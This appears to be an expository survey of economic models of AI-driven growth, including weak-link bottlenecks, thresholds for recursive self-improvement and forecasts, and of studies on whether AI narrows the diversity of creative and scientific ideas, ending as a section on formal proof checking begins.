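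The formula is easiest to follow when σ is one half, where it becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, with one term for each task. Two tasks at 100 each give an output of 50. If machines make Y₁ unlimited, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and output rises to 100, where it stays until somebody improves the other task. This is Amdahl's law again, with a task's share of total cost replacing the share of the work that speeds up.

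In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) calculated how much unlimited software would raise output. They put software at about 2 per cent of American output. When a set of tasks with cost share s becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With s at 0.02 and σ at one half, the factor is 1/0.98, so the economy becomes about 2 per cent richer. They made the same calculation for all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what labour does and a third of output.

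| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if software becomes unlimited | Output if all cognitive work becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times today's | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.38 times |

The value of σ hardly affects the software result but greatly affects the result for cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work makes the economy a little under 20 per cent richer. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 0.61, and at that value the economy becomes nearly 90 per cent richer.

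The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in their present job. If machines wrote all the software, the people who write it now could do other work, which might add about another 2 per cent. The assumption matters much more for cognitive work, because automating it would free half of all labour for the remaining tasks. The right-hand column is therefore a minimum, if those people could do the other jobs.

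### Simulating the next fifty years

These one-off gains leave out the feedback from output to research, so Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which that feedback can accelerate growth. Machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Part of the economy's output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms give more tasks to machines. Since research uses the same mix of machines and people as everything else, automation makes research cheaper too.

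To set the pace of automation, they estimated how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that American industries have always needed and to estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year, which halves it every 41 years.

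Jones and Tonetti combine ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated with output data. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. They call the measurement of automation heroic. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

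They then simulated two futures. In one, AI continues the trend of American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. The figures below come from the March 2026 version, which they label preliminary.

| | AI continues the past trend | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
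| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

The numbers differ between versions. Slides Jones presented in May 2026 show growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast case. His February slides show somewhat faster acceleration than the March version in the case where past trends continue. Growth speeds up slowly in every version.

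Jones and Tonetti considered three futures, in which machines eventually do every task, never do 3 per cent of them, or come ever closer to doing all of them without getting there. If AI continues its past trend, the three look alike for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything. If they cannot, it falls to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. Decades of ordinary data could therefore fail to show which future lies ahead.

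If machines come ever closer to doing all work without ever doing all of it, the long-run growth rate depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output grows by 1 per cent and part of the extra output pays for more research. On the past trend, Φ is 0.95. Population growth of 1 per cent a year then adds 0.95 points to income growth, which pays for more research and adds another 0.90 points (0.95²), and so on, for a total of 19 per cent a year. The model economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5 per cent in 2075.

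Because 0.95 is close to one, small changes in the assumptions matter. Φ depends partly on the long-run share of income that goes to owners of capital, which is about 0.36 in the model. If that share were 0.38 and everything else stayed the same, Φ would exceed one and growth would eventually explode.

At the pace of the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. A simplified, single-equation version of the model then reaches infinite income in about 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the weak links, which machines have to take over before growth can explode.

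### Disputes over the pace

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, accepts much of the model but disputes how fast machines will take over tasks. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. His forecast is higher because he expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade. By his reading, this happens in the 2040s or later in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. He thinks this disagreement explains nearly all the difference between the forecasts, and that the value of σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

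This goes too far, since he also expects energy to limit growth after 2030. If energy is essential, σ still determines how tightly it limits growth. AI systems have rapidly matched people on tests of cognitive work, and his case for robots is mainly an extrapolation from this to physical work. He has a better argument about the data, which end between 2017 and 2023 and so hardly cover the period in which AI became useful for many tasks.

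Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions three of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that innovation improves all tasks together, though inventors have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. It has a single stock of ideas, so advances in AI cannot improve AI faster than they improve anything else. It also assumes that the exponents in Jones's equation will stay the same, but AI may raise both by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

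The point about bottlenecks is the most damaging, because Jones himself argues that weak links earn high returns, and high returns attract investment. But investment may not succeed. Hospitals and builders have long had good reasons to automate nursing and house repairs, yet people still do most of this work. Coey also concedes that it takes a model to beat a model, and he does not offer one.

### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

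In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, even if some tasks always need humans.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and unlimited machines that can do half the tasks. Its output then depends on how much the people get done on the other half. If machines learn half of the remaining tasks, the people can put twice as much work into each task they still have. Fewer weak links also remain, so with σ at one half, the laboratory's maximum output rises fourfold. Each later halving of the human share of tasks raises the maximum fourfold again. If the maximum rises faster than discoveries get harder, people can remain essential without slowing research down.

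*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI research and adds that the ceiling matters only if there is enough machine labour to reach it. Its model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given quantity of computing power produces on those tasks.

Jones's equation combines all research labor into a single quantity, L, so it cannot distinguish more researchers from better ones. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and would say the same of a million copies of a weak model.

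The table shows how capability and efficiency interact in a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. It uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 and expresses the machines' work as the number of researchers needed to do it.

| Machine labour | Research effort if AI can do 90% of tasks | Research effort if AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 55,000 | 101,000 |
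| 1,000,000 | 93,000 | 926,000 |

With 10,000 machine researchers, raising the share of tasks they can do from 90 to 99 per cent barely changes research effort, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. If the share stays at 90 per cent, raising the number of machines from 100,000 to a million less than doubles effort, because human researchers become the bottleneck. Effort grows enormously when both the share and the number rise.

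Tadepalli proves that, with people and chips fixed, AI research accelerates by itself only if both efficiency and the ceiling set by the human tasks more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. He calls the number of doublings in each per doubling of research effort its return, so both returns must exceed one. Progress depends on the lower of the two returns.

He measures efficiency using estimates of how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. His central figure is equivalent to machines becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Staff at leading AI companies grew almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

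Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. From the times people needed for METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that had been left to people. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed. These estimates give a capability return of 3.45.

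Taken at face value, both tests are met, but the efficiency return ranges from 0.45 to 2.52 and the capability return from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, so he considers efficiency the likely bottleneck. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

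The estimates of efficiency range from about 9 per cent a year to more than a threefold improvement, mainly because they measure different things. Estimates of the return for whole fields also vary, from 0.83 for chess programs to about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

The estimate of the capability return is less certain than it looks. Time horizons are measured on software and research tasks with clear right answers, and a laboratory would not hand over a task that its AI gets right only half the time. This matters less because Tadepalli uses only the horizon's growth, not its level, but that growth could also be slower on tasks that are hard to score. He also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If every new idea needs a large test run, millions of machine researchers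 would spend their time waiting for scarce chips.

### When AI research feeds itself

The simplest way to decide whether AI research is accelerating by itself is to start from a chain of influences and ask how strong each link is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so they don't need a theory of which tasks machines can do. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

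In the basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when an AI system needs less computing power to reach the same level of ability, and C is the capability of AI systems. A 1 per cent rise in A affects new discoveries in two ways.

- It affects them directly, because existing algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find. Call this the self-feedback elasticity, a. If a is 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in A increases the number of new discoveries by 0.4 per cent.
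- It also affects them through capability. A 1 per cent rise in A raises C by c per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in C raises new discoveries by b per cent, so the effect is b × c per cent.

The total effect is a + b × c. The growth rate of A is the number of new discoveries divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent and discoveries rise by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate goes up, which makes the next rise come sooner. If discoveries rise by less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a + b × c > 1.

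For example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows. The growth rate of efficiency falls by about 13 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If better AI systems become more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04, so progress accelerates and the growth rate rises by about 3 per cent with each doubling.

Passing the threshold need not cause a sudden jump. If efficiency is tripling every year when the total reaches 1.04, and the total stays there, efficiency would be growing about fourfold a year after five years and would in theory become infinite after about 23. A rapid explosion requires a total well above one.

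The total can also fall back below one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program with two necessary parts, only one of which AI improves. If the parts use equal amounts of compute at first, reducing one part's compute to zero only halves what the program needs. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, as in Amdahl's law.

AI may become very good at improving algorithms, a task with quick and exact feedback, without becoming much better at tasks that matter to the rest of the economy. AI research could then speed up while economic growth hardly changed, so the slow forecasts for the economy are compatible with the fast ones for AI.

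The basic model leaves out the effect of revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and more chips make AI more capable. Davidson and colleagues developed the general theory for many such loops at once. They arrange the elasticities in a matrix that shows how strongly each stock, such as algorithms or chips, affects the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a number that summarizes these effects, exceeds one.

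If two technologies each feed back on themselves with an elasticity of 0.4 and on each other with an elasticity of 0.5, their combined elasticity is 0.9 and growth fades. If the elasticity between them is 0.7 instead, the combined elasticity is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although neither technology could have accelerated alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loops through the wider economy out of their calculation, and expect them to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

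### Nine per cent against fifteen

To apply their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed one.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are assumed to have tripled each year, so the return is one. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The third value, the response of research effort to capability, cannot be measured directly. The condition holds if the three values multiply to at least one. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 is about one, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so moving to the newer model would have had to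 raise the company's research productivity by 15 per cent.

For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had multiplied their productivity by four. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, so the loop is just over half as strong as it needs to be.

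This estimate is probably too high in one respect, because engineers judged their own productivity and Cunningham and colleagues think they overestimated it. Engineering is also only part of research, so quadrupling engineering output would increase total research effort less than fourfold.

In another respect, the 9 per cent estimate may be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and recent gains were probably larger than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the return there would have been 15 per cent a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

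The threshold is uncertain too. The paper takes its figure of a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms from a 2024 study, but it also cites an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. But research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold, since companies now give AI agents far more computing power, and that would raise the threshold again. Because its answer changes with one disputed input, the calculation can't settle the question either way.

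The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps as much as an equal increase in computing power at any scale, but some evidence suggests that the best new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is computing power T multiplied by either algorithm quality A or T, whichever is smaller. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises.

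### Forecasts and the assumption that separates them

In the slowest forecasts, AI modestly improves the existing economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Jones and Tonetti's own simulation of the past trend, with 2.5 per cent growth by 2075, is in the same range for the next few decades. Their simulation at the pace of computers and the blogger's forecast of 30 per cent growth by 2040 are among the fastest forecasts.

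In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In the growth models, such a system would not be enough for an explosion, because the successor might be only slightly better and harder to improve.

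The fast and slow forecasts differ mainly in how quickly they assume machines will become able to do the tasks that only people can do now. The models' settings include a numerical value for this speed.

| What the rate describes | Time for the share of tasks left to people to halve |
|---|---|
| American business since 1950, from Jones and Tonetti | 41 years |
| The whole economy at the pace of the computer industry, from Jones and Tonetti | 17 years |
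| AI research, from better software alone, implied by Tadepalli's estimates | 7 months |

The figures in the table differ partly because they cover different tasks. Tadepalli's rate comes from tasks that a program can attempt on a computer and an evaluator can score. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

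If he is right, the rate for software would spread to the rest of the economy within a few years, and the slow simulations would greatly underestimate the pace of change. The history of self-driving cars gives some reason to doubt this. Jones's slides use them as an example of how long weak links can take to clear, because driverless cars finished a desert race held by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

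## Whether AI narrows or widens the range of ideas, 2022 to 2026

The growth models in the previous section count new ideas but don't measure how much they differ. The differences matter for cumulative culture because skill in Henrich's model cannot rise if all the copies are alike. Combining ideas also requires different ones. A hundred distinct ideas make 4,950 pairs, but if half of the ideas repeat the other half, the remaining 50 make only 1,225.

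After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, millions of people began getting suggestions from the same few language models. These models tend to produce phrases and ideas that were common in their training text, which could make people's work more alike. But that text covers nearly every field, so the models can also show specialists ideas from fields they have not studied.

### Better stories that resemble one another

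In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured how AI suggestions affect individual stories and a collection of stories as a whole. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, they asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4, a leading model at the time, for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

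Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. Usefulness here meant suiting the audience and having prospects as a book. The gains went mostly to writers who had done badly on an earlier test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the best scorers, whom the AI hardly helped.

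The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, each story was 0.9 points more similar to the others in its group when writers could get one AI idea, and 0.7 points when they could get five. These increases are about a tenth of the range that the unaided stories covered. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which every writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower choice. The raters could not see the narrowing because each read only six stories.

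The effect is small and comes from one model and one round of writing. Nobody read the stories and then wrote new ones based on them, so the experiment cannot show whether the similarity among the stories would grow or fade over time.

### Productive scientists and narrower fields

Scientific papers show a similar contrast. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with its classifications. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 per cent of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the study largely concerns older methods for finding patterns in data.

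Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. More ambitious or better-funded scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause.

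The researchers measured breadth by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the area each batch covered. The typical diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of some two hundred sub-fields. How much AI scientists used on a topic had almost no relation to its popularity or funding, but depended heavily on how much data was available.

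Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many people working on the same popular problem without taking notice of each other. They also report that the most similar pairs of papers that did not cite each other were far closer in subject than the most similar pairs that did. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of those pairs would be closer by chance alone.

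The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. That depends on whether AI papers replace work on other subjects or add to it. Suppose 100 researchers write 100 papers a year, 90 of which contain a new idea, and with AI they write 300, 150 of which do. The share with a new idea falls from 90 to 50 per cent, but the number of new ideas rises by two-thirds. Readers then have three times as many papers to search, and Chu and Evans found that new work has more trouble getting noticed in crowded fields.

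*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to combine knowledge in more novel ways and receive more citations, though this depends on how researchers use the AI. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because individual papers can be more novel even if AI papers as a group cover a narrower range, as happened with the stories.

AI can also draw researchers to neglected subjects by supplying data that nobody had. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein, which found that after DeepMind released AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structure was already known.

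### Groups that mix people and machines

The story writers all drew on the same model and never saw one another's work. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people and machines instead built on each other's results. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and every round began with the best guess so far.

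The researchers ran 200 games in each of four arrangements: a different person played each round, one person played all ten rounds, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash played all ten, or people and Gemini took rounds in random order. They did not tell people that some guesses came from a machine. They later added games with a second model, GPT-5.1.

| Who played | Best score per round, on average | Share of guesses that were different words |
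|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 0.29 |
| Gemini | 65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 73 | 0.37 |
| People and Gemini | 88 | 0.58 |

Games with only people fell between the machines and the mixed groups. People who played alone used the widest range of words (0.86) but did worse than people who inherited one another's guesses. The mixed groups were ahead early on, but the people-only groups caught up in the last two rounds, so the machine mainly helped people do well sooner.

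In 99 per cent of their rounds, the machines tried words closely related to the one they inherited, even when it had a poor score. People tried something quite different when the score was low and stayed with related words when it was high. In the mixed groups, Gemini's results improved considerably because people gave it better starting words.

Making Gemini's answers more random made its words somewhat more varied but did not improve its scores. The game therefore provided no support for Patel's idea that language models' mistakes might drive innovation. The useful variety came from players who searched differently.

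The experiment agrees with Doshi and Hauser's more than its title suggests, since the mixed groups also used fewer different words than the human groups did. Losing variety did little harm because the game had one right answer and gave a score after every guess, so groups could abandon bad ideas at once. A collection of stories has no right answer, and its variety is part of its value. Mixing people with AI may help there too. Li and colleagues cite a creative-writing experiment by Shiiku and co-workers in which AI agents started ahead but became less diverse, while mixed groups started behind and gradually improved.

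### Using AI as a complement or as a substitute

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over many generations. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) therefore extended Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They assume that AI reduces both the average loss in copying, α, and the spread in learners' results, β. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but do the work themselves, which in the main comparison reduces α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent. People who use it as a substitute let it do most of the work, which halves both.

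Their equations give the following results for a population of 1,000 in which, without AI, α is 5 and β is 1.

| Way of working | How far the average learner falls short of the person copied | How much skill rises per generation if everyone works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| AI as a complement | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| AI as a substitute | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the model, using AI as a substitute is the best choice for each person, but it gives the population the worst outcome. Substitution reduces the average learner's loss, but it leaves hardly anyone far above the average, and the next generation copies the best learner. People tend to adopt the habits of those who are doing better, so if everybody mixes, everyone ends up using AI as a substitute. In the simulations, populations that used AI as a substitute were ahead at first, but those that used it as a complement overtook them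 after 18 generations.

In the same equations, AI slows progress when it reduces the best learner's advantage over the most common result, β(ε + ln N), by more than it reduces the loss, α. In the example, the advantage is about 7.5 and the loss is 5, so cutting both by the same percentage slows progress. If AI halved the spread, β, but cut the loss by only a fifth, the advantage would be about 3.7 against a loss of 4, and skill would decline. The best learner's advantage is greater in a larger population, so there is more to lose, and substitution also did more damage there in the simulations.

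Using AI as a complement can prevail if people learn mostly within separate groups, because groups that keep their variety eventually do better and others copy them. In a simulation, it prevailed when 85 per cent of contacts stayed within the group, but with other settings it needed more than 90 per cent. Few real professions are that closed, and people in all of them can use the same chatbots. Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisations distinct and training a variety of specialised models.

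The sizes of the two reductions are assumptions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested even Henrich's original model directly. They also point out that AI might shorten each generation. In the example, substitution would match unaided work if it halved the length of each generation.

A more basic limitation of this model is that its AI only helps people copy and never discovers anything, unlike the programs that Go professionals learned from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes such programs as a new source of cultural variation, along with image generators that can produce hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds. Zhong and colleagues accept that AI can help people reach the best solution where the goal is well defined, but they see the long-term risk in open-ended work, where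 people have to find new directions.

### How far apart the combined ideas are

Weitzman argued that growth depends on how many combinations of ideas people can process, and AI might help them combine ideas that are less alike. Bazzichi and colleagues ask whether firms would choose to do so. In their model, the less alike two ideas are, the greater the distance between them. Physicists' methods and financial markets, for example, are far apart, and combining them produced econophysics. Distant combinations fail more often, but those that succeed add more to knowledge and earn the firm more. The successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces its product.

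AI helps most with distant combinations. In the simulation, a combination at distance two is 37 per cent as likely to succeed as one at distance one when people do all the research, and 61 per cent as likely when AI does half the research tasks. This encourages firms to be more ambitious.

But AI also helps their rivals, and a distant success gives those rivals more opportunities. Firms lose more from helping rivals when innovation is already fast. Suppose a firm discounts future profits at 5 per cent a year, and an ambitious invention would increase by half its yearly risk of being replaced. If the risk rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the firm's monopoly loses 12.5 per cent of its value. If it rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the monopoly loses 29 per cent.

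In the main simulation, as AI does more research tasks, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until its share reaches about 80 per cent, and then nearer ones. Knowledge still keeps growing faster because smaller innovations arrive more often. With settings that make rivals a greater threat, distance peaks when AI does about 25 per cent of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 per cent. If distant successes did not give rivals extra opportunities, more automation would never lead firms to choose nearer combinations.

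Bazzichi and colleagues also show that firms choose combinations that are closer than is best for society whenever a typical discovery adds less than about 172 per cent to the stock of knowledge. Practically any real discovery adds less than that, so in the model firms are too cautious with or without AI.

Models by Joshua Gans, which the paper summarises, predict the opposite order. Moderately capable AI makes well-understood subjects easier to work on, so scientists stay with them. Only highly capable AI leads them to more novel research. Gans varies how capable AI is, whereas Bazzichi and colleagues vary how many tasks it does. Neither account tests its predictions on data. The argument about monopolies applies better to companies than to university scientists, who keep the credit for a discovery after somebody improves on it.

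### When people stop adding to what AI draws on

AI could also reduce the supply of ideas by giving people less reason to work things out for themselves. In 2024 Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* attributes this to language models' tendency to produce answers near the centre of what people have written, which makes that knowledge easy to reach and the rest easy to neglect. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. The article spreads the model's list, but AI-text detectors would not flag it because the journalist wrote the text. Journalists who rely on Google's top results do something similar, but AI makes it much easier. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), AI also leaves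 a few companies to decide which knowledge spreads.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, presented an economic model in which AI reduces people's effort to learn. For example, a doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. Colleagues get most of the benefit, so doctors put in less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI. In the model, accurate AI advice about each patient reduces that effort further. General knowledge shrinks, and because doctors need it to make sense of particular cases, their remaining effort achieves less.

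How far this goes depends on how much people cut their effort when the stock of knowledge falls. In a simplified calculation, AI advice reduces effort by 20 per cent and the stock is proportional to effort. If each 1 per cent fall in the stock reduces effort by another 0.5 per cent, the stock settles 36 per cent lower. If each such fall reduces effort by another 0.9 per cent, the stock settles 89 per cent lower. At 1 per cent or more, the stock falls towards zero.

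In the full model, a society whose people react strongly can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none. Once AI advice is accurate enough, collapse is the only possible outcome. More accurate AI therefore helps people up to a point and can harm them beyond it, and the paper considers deliberately making the advice less precise. That would mean giving today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones. Better ways of pooling what people learn avoid this trade-off, and in the model they always help. If AI can generate some useful knowledge without people, general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero.

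Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that people ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, because they use AI instead. People also read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Fewer contributions need not mean less new knowledge, since many of the missing questions would probably have repeated old ones. Any effect on the training of newcomers may matter more. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI averaged two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other teams.

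Critics mostly question the model's assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse follows only if people sharply reduce their effort, which summaries of the paper often leave out. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces everybody at once with an identical new generation. Real generations overlap and people want different things, and Robbins thinks that accounting for this would change the conclusions about stability. Older people who learned without AI could slow a collapse, but they would prevent one only if enough younger people kept learning. People who enjoy learning regardless of what AI can do would keep the stock of knowledge above zero. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, largely agrees with the model and emphasises that people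 have less reason to retrace how something was discovered when AI gives them the result.

Anthropologists know a related problem as Rogers' paradox. Copying saves effort, so copiers do better than people who learn for themselves as long as copiers are rare. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy outdated information from one another, until they do no better than people who learn for themselves and the population has gained nothing from copying. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and co-workers found the same paradox in a model of people who copy from AI. It disappeared when people could relearn something for themselves after copying had failed. The paper also cites a model by Baumann and co-workers in which AI becomes less useful as more people rely on it, and people can end up worse off than before AI.

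In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI systems that pool what people in one place or field know improve learning in every setting they consider. They also find that replacing these systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs about at least one subject less accurate. This finding, like Zhong and colleagues' on separate groups, favours several sources over one.

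### When AI adds ideas and when it removes them

AI can ease the human limit on combining ideas, since a biologist can now ask it about a method from physics without first studying physics for years. Whether the range of ideas then grows depends on how people use AI and what problem they are working on.

| What matters | AI widens the range when | AI narrows it when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI contributes | It searches where people have not, or supplies missing data | It repeats what was common in its training text | Go records, protein research, the story experiment |
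| What people do | They keep searching and build on its results | They hand over most of the work | The word game and simulations |
| How quickly bad ideas show | At once | Slowly or never | A comparison of the word game with the stories |
| How many systems people use | Several different ones | The same one for everybody | The word game and models |
| What happens to what people learn | They share it | They stop learning, or keep it to themselves | Models, and falling activity on public websites |

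AI is most useful where a clear score makes bad ideas quick to spot, so scientists who want to benefit from it have reason to choose problems with such a score and plenty of data. Each scientist may then search more widely within the chosen problem, but questions without good data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, attract fewer people.

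## Checking the output of AI in mathematics, software and publishing, 2025 to 2026

New work adds to knowledge only once somebody can tell whether it is right. Mathematics, software and academic publishing show how this checking is affected when machines produce more, because AI can write a proof, a program or a paper without waiting for a laboratory. Computers can do nearly all of the checking for a proof, part of it for a program, and little of it for a paper.

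### How a computer checks a proof

A referee who checks an ordinary proof has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before. In a formal proof, the author writes every definition and step in a language precise enough for a program to do this instead. Most of the recent AI results use a language called Lean.

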